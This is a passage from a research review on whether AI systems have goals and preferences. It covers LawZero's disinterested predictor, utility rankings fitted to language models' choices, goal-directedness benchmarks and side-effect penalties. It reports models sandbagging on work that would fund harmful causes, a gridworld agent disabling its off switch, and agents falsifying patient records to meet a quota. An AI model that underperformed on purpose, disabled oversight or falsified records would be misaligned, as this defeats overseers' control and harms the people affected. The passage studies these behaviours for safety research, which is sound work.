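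Now suppose the company runs several copies of the network in different towns for a month and keeps the copy with the lowest loss. A copy that publishes 95% beats one that publishes 50% because of how its forecasts affected the town. The winner may still be a very simple network that always outputs 95%. But if the company repeated the contest with more capable networks, it might end up with one that worked out which announcements made customers predictable. For that network, shortages would be a means to a low loss. One could test for the difference by telling each network that nobody will see its forecast. The simple network would still output 95%, while the capable one would have no reason to exaggerate.

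Researchers call this feedback "performativity". *Take Goodhart Seriously* points out that performativity can build up over several rounds of retraining or within a single round, and that a system's influence on its own data grows with its influence on the world. However, the paper's central argument assumes a fixed environment, because results on performativity are still preliminary.

### LawZero's disinterested predictor

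Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build a predictor with no stake in outcomes, a design he calls Scientist AI. In his 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he compares it to the laws of physics, which yield predictions but have no preference about how things turn out.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a classifier trained with log likelihood, which amounts to the log loss above, is not. They say a classifier would have a preference if its designers artificially gave one class double weight.

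The shortage forecaster shows what doubling the weight does. If shortages follow 30% of mornings of a certain kind, the ordinary log loss is lowest at a forecast of 30%. If the training program counts every shortage twice, the loss is lowest at

(2 × 0.3) / (2 × 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.46.

The second network probably doesn't prefer shortages. It outputs 46% because of how its training weighted errors, and it would do so even if nobody read the forecast. To prefer an outcome, a system must act for the sake of some difference in the world, and this network only has a bias. The company may have the preference, since it might have doubled the weight because a missed shortage costs more than a false alarm.

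Fornasiere and colleagues do not regard a language model trained purely to match human text as goal-directed, but such a model will often behave like an agent because it imitates people, who write with purposes. LawZero's remedy is to label measurements and proven results in the training data as facts, and nearly everything else as a claim by a particular source. For example, the data would record as a fact that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but not that it does. The predictor has to infer how likely each claim is to be true from the evidence as a whole. It might give a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

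*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument in full. The training it describes aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with broad initial assumptions (the prior) and updating them on a fixed set of data. Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, which means that the loss, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the network may not favour a predictor because of what its answers cause or what anyone expects them to cause. Later events can enter the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

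The month-long contest between towns breaks this rule. A company would also break it by comparing how accurate several systems had been in use and keeping the best one, as most buyers of a forecasting system would. The rule therefore applies to the institution as well as the training code.

A predictor still has to account for its own influence, or its forecasts will be wrong whenever people react to them. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking it only hypothetical questions in training, such as how likely a shortage would be if it published a forecast of 95%. It can answer "95%" to that question and "50%" when asked about publishing 50%, without favouring either. A separate program, the scaffold, then chooses which forecast to publish, using criteria that people have written down and can inspect. If one criterion is to avoid harm, the scaffold will publish 50%. The preference for fewer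 shortages is then in the scaffold's criteria rather than in the predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem.

### What the formal property forbids

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Let σ be any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves the probabilities in the prior. A predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if, for every such rearrangement,

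*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*),

where *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability it gives to *y* in the context *x*. Loosely, it has to treat two futures alike if nothing in the prior or the past distinguishes them.

Their example is a point that moves one step left or right along a line. The predictor publishes a probability for a step to the right, and any value it publishes between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability, so it could steer the point. Swapping left and right is one of the permitted rearrangements, so the predictor must give a step right from 3 the same probability as a step left from −3. To steer the point to 5, it would have to publish 75% for a step right from both places, but if it publishes 75% at 3, it must publish 25% at −3. A consequence-invariant predictor therefore cannot steer towards 5 from every position.

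Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor could still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The formal property rules out a preference only where some permitted rearrangement swaps the preferred outcome for another. There may be no rearrangement that turns evenings with a shortage into evenings without one and leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If so, the equation would offer little protection against a predictor that favoured shortages, though the informal ban on rewarding consequences would still apply. Bengio and colleagues leave the question of how the ban and the equation are related to future work.

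They prove that the Bayesian posterior has the formal property. A network with random parameters will almost certainly lack it because its errors are lopsided, so they do not require it of every network during training. They require it instead of the training process, which must update two networks in corresponding ways if they differ only by a permitted rearrangement.

### How rare are dangerous predictors?

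Training that never rewards steering could still accidentally produce a predictor that steers. Bengio and colleagues try to limit the chance of this for predictors that operate behind a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a harm the designers have specified. If the increase is too large, the scaffold withholds the answer. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the figure.

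A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, its answers would raise the odds of the harm by more than a set limit. The main theorem is

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Randomly initialised networks are sorted into narrow bands by their loss, and *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within any band. The proof is short because the dangerous share after training is at most *C* × *R* in every band, and therefore at most *C* × *R* overall. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* a thousand, the probability of training producing a dangerous network would be at most one in a million. If *C* were a billion instead, the theorem would guarantee nothing.

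The case for a small *R* is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor screening a mental-health chatbot's messages. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of them as safe. If 1% of the networks in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

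They describe the figure as illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence. The figure probably still gives the wrong impression, because a network's errors often have a common cause. A network that rated all flattery harmless might make thousands of these errors at once. If one network in a thousand in some band had that fault, and it was enough to cause the harm, *R* would be at least one in a thousand. They answer that errors spread over many outputs tend to move a network into a different loss band, and that few of the more localised patterns serve any one harmful plan. That is plausible for elaborate plots, but less so for harms that a single recurring error could cause.

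Even if dangerous predictors are rare, their rarity alone is not much protection, as an example from Bengio's talk shows. In Go, perhaps one move in a hundred is good enough against a decent opponent. A player choosing at random would have a 10^−200 chance of making about 100 such moves in a row. Yet programs trained by reinforcement learning play Go extremely well, because wins and losses guide training towards the tiny fraction of strategies that work. Training with a similar signal could find dangerous predictors even if they were just as rare.

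Most of the argument therefore depends on *C*. Under consequence invariance, no update responds to whether a predictor's answers lead to harm. Training might still favour dangerous predictors indirectly, if danger happened to correlate with something that training does respond to. Bengio and colleagues expect such correlations to be weak, but the theorem assumes a limit on them and does not derive one. They also concede that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the relevant errors barely affect the loss. In practice, neither *C* nor *R* can be calculated directly.

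### What the argument leaves out

The bound covers only harm that comes from hidden aims or coordinated errors in the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude ordinary errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, rigged data, and interactions between predictors. They measure danger by the harm expected under the ideal posterior, so a hazard that the data do not reveal would not count. They also have to assume that even the ideal predictor would be safe behind its guardrail, because many individually acceptable releases could add up to serious harm.

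Designers must also define the harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is enough here, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, and training does not push the predictor to find gaps in it.

One objection is that a capable enough network might develop an internal planner with aims of its own that no part of training rewarded. The reply is that the planner would have to distort many safety judgements in a consistent way, and that such patterns are rare whatever causes them. This reply again relies on the claim that *R* and *C* are small, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that.

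The network may also contain information that its answers do not reveal. In the design, a second component proposes explanations in plain language, and the predictor must assign a probability to each step. Bengio and colleagues expect this to expose most hidden reasoning but accept that some of what the network has learned might never be put into words. When someone at his talk asked which part of the plan was most likely to be difficult, Bengio mentioned a related risk, that statements inside the system could drift from their ordinary meaning.

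The paper contains no experiments and leaves empirical tests of its main assumptions to future work. It suggests that researchers could try to refute the claim about *R* by training many predictors, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that *R* is large, but finding none would not show that it is small, since the search might have missed them. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is building the system in stages and testing each component as it goes.

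### LeCun's objective-driven systems

Yann LeCun, executive chairman of AMI Labs (ThePrint, *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*), wants future systems to have objectives. In his 2024 slides, he calls for machines that learn how the world works, plan actions "so as to fulfill an objective", and are safe by design rather than through later fine-tuning. He gave much the same list in a Paris talk (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*).

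A system of this kind would be built to have a stake in outcomes. It would be similar to the dispatcher but far more capable, with a written objective that people could read and replace. Reading the objective would show what the system was trying to achieve, but not what would happen to the quantities it omitted.

LeCun doubts that present systems have anything comparable. According to Brown University's (2026) report of a talk he gave there in April, he thinks they have no concept of how their actions might affect the world. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the test in which GPT-4 got a user to say "monkey" because "banana" would follow. Even if he is right, training can select a system by its effects without the system having such a concept, as it does with the network that always publishes 95%, which has no concept of customers.

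The disagreement with Bengio is narrow. Bengio and colleagues accept that a useful system as a whole may need objectives, and deny only that its model of the world needs any preference about what happens. They consider the objection that a useful system has to run experiments, use tools and adapt, and that a predictor without goals would be outcompeted by systems that have them. They answer that the scaffold around the predictor can do all of this for explicit purposes while the predictor stays neutral. However, they have not designed such an agent, and whether it could compete remains open.

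Bengio's concern also applies to the learned model of the world that LeCun's planner would contain. If engineers trained that model only to match a fixed record, training would no more favour distorted predictions than it did for the shortage forecaster trained on old data. If they instead kept whichever version led to the best results in use, they would be selecting it for its consequences, and an error could survive because it steered the planner towards better scores.

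## Experiments on the preferences of language models

The simplest way to investigate what existing language models prefer is to offer a model two outcomes and ask it to choose. Bengio's argument and LeCun's doubts don't show what these models prefer, because Bengio's argument is about a predictor that nobody has finished building and LeCun's doubts are about what language models understand.

### Fitting a utility scale to choices

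In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, an asteroid devastating the Earth, or the United States adopting a national carbon tax. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, so that a habit of answering "A" would not look like a preference.

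A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Mazeika and colleagues treated utility as a quantity that fluctuates. In their model, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and

P(*x* chosen over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ).

Φ is the function that uses the normal bell curve to turn a gap between two averages into a probability. Suppose that the carbon tax has an average utility of 1.0 and the kayak 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. The gap is 0.8 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the model should choose the tax about 79% of the time. A program fits the averages and variances to the recorded choices, and the researchers then test them on choices left out of the fitting. This scale can fail the test, unlike Shah's artificial utility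 function, which fits any behaviour, because no set of numbers will predict choices that have no order to them.

The scale predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but for the largest models fewer than 1% did. When the options included gambles, larger models also gave each gamble a utility closer to the average utility of its possible results, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require.

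Some of the rankings were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve, *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country, then found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves gave equal utility. Because the curve is logarithmic, modest gaps in utility become large ratios, so the direction of the bias is better established than its size. For example, if *a* is 0.5 for both countries, a gap of 1.15 on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3 produces a ratio of ten to one.

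The researchers also tested whether models value some outcomes as means to others. In 20 small scenarios, each of two starting states could lead to a good or a bad final state with different probabilities. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a starting state that leads to the good ending 70% of the time should be worth 0.7. The utilities of larger models fitted this pattern better, and the fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. They conclude that the models value some outcomes as means. But a model that had only learned how people talk about hard work and promotion would probably produce the same ratings.

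These experiments show that many models have a fairly orderly ranking of outcomes. They do not yet show an outcome preference, because answering "A" does not make the carbon tax more likely and the model gives up nothing by choosing it.

### Changes of wording and context

Critics often object that the ranking depends on how researchers ask. Forcing a model to answer "A" or "B" makes it choose even when it would otherwise have declined. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that three models stated with the principles behind their choices in concrete scenarios. It excluded one of them, Claude, from the main analysis because Claude was so often neutral that it had no consistent stated preference to compare. Averaging over the two orders in which the options can be presented also hides some of this dependence, since a model that always answers "A" will appear indifferent between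 every pair of outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the wording of questions changed how GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini ranked outcomes. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The rankings from the different versions of the questions correlated strongly. This is good evidence that spelling and labels don't determine the ranking in these two models, though a correlation over hundreds of outcomes can be high even if many closely ranked outcomes switch places.

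Changes that give the model a different reason to choose have larger effects. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between ordinary and premium products after reading a cue that suggested either pleasure or practicality. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after a cue about pleasure as after one about practicality. Describing the purchase as a special treat rather than a normal one raised the rate by 248%, while paying with a gift card rather than from a bank account raised it by 36%. People respond to such cues too, and it isn't irrational to spend more on a treat. But a researcher who measures a model's preference in one context cannot assume that the model will have the same preference in another.

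Preferences about the environment seem to be an example of this. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the weight that models gave to their own payoff, a partner's payoff and environmental outcomes, first from standard one-off questions and then from their moves in strategic games. Every model gave the environment a high weight in the questions, but the weights on both the environment and the partner's payoff were substantially lower in the games. Someone who relied on the questions would have overestimated how much these models would sacrifice for cleaner air in the games.

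### Working for a preferred outcome

One can directly test whether a ranking motivates a model by making a preferred outcome depend on how well the model does another task. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran this test on seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

They first repeated the choice experiment with four lists of outcomes. One list was about saving various numbers of people of different religions, one about saving people of different nationalities, one about saving animals of different species, and one about political policies. They fitted a separate utility scale for each model and list. These scales predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%. Within any one religion, nationality or species, the models almost always ranked saving more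 above saving fewer. GPT-5.4 mini ranked phasing out coal power by 2030 among its top three policies.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese. In the prompt, Zhou and Ackerman described a competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. They ran each task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces in both orders without seeing the outcomes, and a majority vote decided the result.

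There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and list, which made 8,400 comparisons. The judges reached a verdict on 3,865, and the rest were ties, which Zhou and Ackerman left out of the win rates. They ran several other comparisons in the same way to find out what did affect the quality of the writing.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
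| Request for maximum effort against no such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Preferred outcome against funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

The first result is hard to distinguish from chance. It was also close to chance for each task, ranging from 47.9% for translations to 53.8% for grant abstracts, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The stakes were often very unequal. On the religion list, every model's three favourite outcomes each involved saving 1,000 people, and its three least favourite each involved saving one.

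Asking the models for effort improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations, with a win rate of 84.0% for essays and 61.8% for translations. This shows that the models could have done better and that the judges could tell. The request also made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, whereas offering a preferred outcome lengthened them by fewer than two words. Offering a preferred outcome therefore did not elicit the extra effort the models were capable of.

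Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. If the outcomes had merely been too weak as incentives, pairs with a bigger gap in utility should have shown a bigger effect, but there was no reliable trend. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The result did not depend on judgements of style either, because on a set of programming problems the models solved 57.7% when a preferred outcome was at stake, 59.5% when a less preferred one was, and 57.3% with no incentive. The main interval is compatible with a small benefit, perhaps a win rate of 53%, but not with one close to the effect of simply asking.

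The result for harmful causes makes it less likely that models ignored the sponsor altogether, as they might have done because the competition was obviously invented. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and removed outright refusals before judging. Work that would fund one of these causes won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which the prompt named no cause, and for grant abstracts the figure was 29.9%. Merely mentioning a sponsor probably doesn't explain the difference, since attaching preferred outcomes to the task had no such effect.

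Zhou and Ackerman say that this looks like sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. If so, the models were acting on an outcome, because they wrote badly to keep money from a harmful cause. But unpleasant text might also disrupt the writing, or trigger a trained reluctance, without the model aiming at anything. The test from Ward and colleagues could help to separate these explanations. An experimenter could tell the model that the sponsor will fund the harmful cause whoever wins. Bad writing would then prevent nothing, so a model that had been trying to prevent the harm should write normally again, while one that was only put off by the text should still write badly.

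A reader commenting on *do llms have desires*, a forum post about the experiment, objected that ranking one person against one giant panda is different from caring about saving people, but admitted that it is hard to put lives at stake in a realistic essay task. The researchers replied that a more explicit scenario would also give the model a stronger hint about what they wanted. Both points are fair, and only further experiments with other tasks can settle how much they matter.

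A related objection comes from psychology. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that even in people, broad personality traits predict specific behaviour only weakly, and that asking whether someone intends to do a particular thing works much better. Similarly, a model's ranking of nations and policies may be too remote from essay writing to predict it. That would explain the result without implying that models have no motives at all. But it would not support the inference Zhou and Ackerman set out to test, that an alarming ranking reveals a motive that guides what a model does elsewhere.

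### Advice and refusals

Models' preference rankings do appear to affect some of their behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the premise that a model can't strategically pursue a bad goal unless its preferences influence what it does. Earlier experiments had often told models how to act, which made it hard to distinguish preference from obedience. Slama and colleagues instead measured models' preferences between entities and tested whether these influenced later behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' donation advice and refusal patterns matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

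The two sets of results are compatible. Advising someone where to donate takes much the same judgement as choosing between two outcomes, so a model can apply the same ranking to both. Similarly, when Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Writing a better essay to win money for a cause also requires the model to treat its own effort as a means to the outcome.

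A biased ranking can do harm even if the model would never work harder for what it ranks highly. If many people ask the model where to give money, its advice could move a lot of money towards its top-ranked causes. The advice would reflect the ranking, but the resulting flow of money could still be a side effect.

Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, because of the cost. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences, so preferences may affect effort in larger or newer models even though they did not in the ones tested.

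### Goals that come from a prompt

Most people who use a language model give it a goal, so it matters how hard a model pursues a goal that someone has set. Success alone is a poor measure, since a model may fail because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what models achieved with what they could have achieved by making full use of their abilities:

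goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score).

A score of 1 means that the model fully used its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than acting at random. A less capable model can therefore score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has. Maximum entropy goal-directedness does not adjust for ability in this way.

In the simplest task, a model was given three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error, so a model that wanted the tallest tower had a reason to keep measuring.

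To estimate each model's full ability, the researchers separately asked it only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose random pairs average 15.0 cm, the simulated builder's towers average 16.8 cm, and the model's own towers average 16.2 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (16.2 − 15.0) / (16.8 − 15.0), or about 0.67.

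The other three tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model only had to name the best division. In another, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task also required it to measure the blocks first. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

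Most of the models performed below their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, so close on some tasks that the data could not show whether they fell short. GPT-4o followed building instructions almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than the others when it also had to plan, so it received a lower score.

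The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something more general than a reaction to one prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that the answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its estimated ability.

A low score could mean that the model pursues goals weakly in general, or that it is also pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained their models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. If so, the poor tower is a side effect of saving time. Their measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so it cannot show which explanation is right. They also left out models that reason at length before acting, because these often invented the simulator's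 replies, and all eight models they tested are now old.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own goals. In their game, players repeatedly pick one of six potions and try to discover its two or four ingredients and their correct order. A surprise test at the end covers all six potions. The researchers compared 175 people with five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran each model 50 times.

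People gradually explored and learned the recipes, and differed a good deal from one another. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept making the same potion or performed surprisingly badly. Separate runs of the same model were very similar. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a student taking part in the study, helped only a little.

A model that keeps making a potion it has mastered behaves as if it wanted a high success rate, although nobody told it to maximise one. But it may equally be continuing the pattern in its record of earlier turns, which each prompt included. To test this, researchers could give the model a record in which someone else repeatedly tried to make a potion and failed. If the model copied the failed attempts, pattern continuation would be the better explanation.

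### Looking for the goal inside a model

If having a preference requires a stored goal, then showing that a model has preferences requires evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of evidence on one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025. The model saw a text version of a square grid with walls and had to move one step at a time to a marked goal. The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares across and from completely open to maze-like. For each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

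The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. So unlike the CoinRun agent, the model did not depend on the goal being in a familiar place to succeed.

Another set of grids tested whether the model treated a key as a means or an end. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. An agent that wanted the key only as a means should have ignored it, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were inefficient, but 75% of those were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it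 had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. If they are right, part of its behaviour came from a habit that did not serve the goal in the prompt or, apparently, any other goal.

The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a particular fact from the model's internal activity. Each probe took the activity and the coordinates of a square, and classified the square as the model's position, the goal, a wall or open floor. The better type of probe was right for about 70% of squares, and it usually placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions. A simpler linear probe was only 39.1% accurate on grids where the better one reached 75.7%.

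The researchers used these decoded maps to reinterpret the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid would have been right on the decoded one, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. The figure probably overstates this, because two of the four possible moves on an open grid are often equally good, so even an inaccurate map will make many wrong moves look right. The share was highest where walls were sparse and fell to 37.4% in the mazes. Overall, the decoded maps were also slightly worse than the true grids at predicting the model's moves, but they were better when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal.

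Other probes tested for plans. One predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activity just after the model had finished reasoning, and 41.5% of the time from activity before the reasoning began. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. From the earlier activity, the same type of probe predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Some information about later moves was therefore present before the model had written out any reasoning.

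A probe can read information from a model that the model does not use. The prompt gave the goal's position, so some trace of it would be expected inside the network, and the probes could also read walls, which were not goals. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity and found that they worked better in larger models, but this does not show that the models use what the probes read.

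A stronger test is to change what the model stores, as with the dispatcher's prices. Arghal and colleagues tried this by copying in activity from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. Changing a single layer, at the points where their probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either where it read the grid or immediately before it answered. Replacing that much activity is close to showing the model another grid, so the result does not show where a goal is stored or whether a separate one exists.

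## Experiments in which harm comes with meeting a target

Experimenters can also study what a system is aiming for without looking inside it. They give it a target, either forbid some harm or don't mention it, and count how often the harm occurs as the system pursues the target. These counts don't show whether the harm helped the system meet the target. To find out whether the harm was a means or a side effect, experimenters have to vary whether it is useful and see whether it still occurs.

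### Side effects in gridworlds

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues named negative side effects as a research problem. They argued that an objective covering only part of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task. In *Negative side effects*, Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues describe how a clumsy agent breaks things unrelated to its goal, while a very capable one may use up resources and disrupt anyone who interferes. Only the breakages are strictly side effects, because disrupting someone who is in the way helps the agent reach its goal.

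Researchers began testing for such effects in gridworlds, small simulated floors divided into squares. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square. It also loses points on a score it never observes if, for example, it pushes a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. Its reward therefore gives it no reason to leave the crate alone.

Alex Turner, who had found the 2019 debate between Russell and LeCun so confused, helped to develop one remedy. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each function *i*, the agent learns *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), the most reward it could expect to collect from then on if it took action *a* in state *s*. The penalty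 compares each action with doing nothing:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ | *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing) |

The agent then maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing),

where *R* is the reward for the task and λ sets how cautious the agent should be.

Suppose there are two auxiliary functions, with values of 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing. Pushing the crate into the corner lowers both to 3, so the penalty is 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing by 10 and multiplying by λ = 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, gives a deduction of 0.27. Walking round the crate takes two extra steps. Each step changes the values only to 5.9 and 4.1, a deduction of about 0.01. Reaching the goal earns 1, but it also ends the run and reduces both auxiliary values to zero, which deducts 0.67. The short route, which pushes the crate into the corner, therefore scores about 0.06, and the detour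 scores about 0.30. Without the penalty, the agent would have taken the short route.

In the experiments, as few as five random functions were enough to produce this kind of caution. Turner and colleagues explain that a cornered crate or a broken machine makes many different goals harder to achieve, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue a few random goals will usually protect the ones people care about too.

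The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. Even so, a version that looked only one step ahead failed a test with an off switch. The agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so disabling it was a means to that goal. The penalty was too small to prevent this because most of the effect came later.

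A penalty can also turn a side effect into a means. For example, an agent might be rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal but penalised for any difference from how the world would have been if it had never acted. It might rescue the vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away to reduce its penalty. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues are right that side effects added to an objective are no longer side effects in the original sense, because the agent now has a reason to control them, as the dispatcher did once it faced a carbon price.

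*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended the method to richer simulations, using a single random auxiliary function. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), such measures still applied only to fairly simple environments, because they require the agent's surroundings to be observable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the penalty to language model agents by replacing the learned values with scores from overseers, such as smaller models. Otherwise, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language model agents by evaluating finished systems.

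### Ordered and incentivised misconduct

Many of these evaluations take place in simulated offices, where the agent runs commands and edits files. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios that each combine a task, a key performance indicator and ethical, legal or safety constraints. In one, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial that has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day. Only 30 of the 55 patients qualify, but the agent can edit their records. Without evidence, one model treated the other 25 patients' test results as probable errors and changed them so that everyone qualified.

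Li and colleagues worded each scenario in two ways, keeping the files, tools and constraints the same. In the *mandated* wording they ordered the agent to ensure the result, while in the *incentivised* wording they told it only that something desirable depended on the result. Four language models then scored each run, and a run counted as a violation if its median score fell in the range for intentional misconduct.

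The revised version of the benchmark covers twelve models. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, but GPT-5.5 did so in 21.2% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43.8% and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%. A direct order raised the rate only slightly. Across the 473 pairs in which both runs finished, the models committed violations in 33.6% of mandated runs and 29.4% of incentivised ones. In 50 pairs the violation occurred only under the order, and in 30 it occurred only under the incentive, a pattern Li and colleagues call "proactive deception". Each wording was run only once, so some of these pairs may be borderline cases in which a small change of phrasing changed the result.

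Changing the patients' records looks like a means, because the agent could not otherwise have met the quota. But both wordings mention the target, so comparing them shows the effect of stating it more forcefully, not the effect of having one. A control with a quota of 30, which an honest agent could meet, would show whether the agent falsified records to meet the quota or was merely careless about unusual results. An agent that did it for the quota should then leave the records alone, while a careless one would probably still "correct" them.

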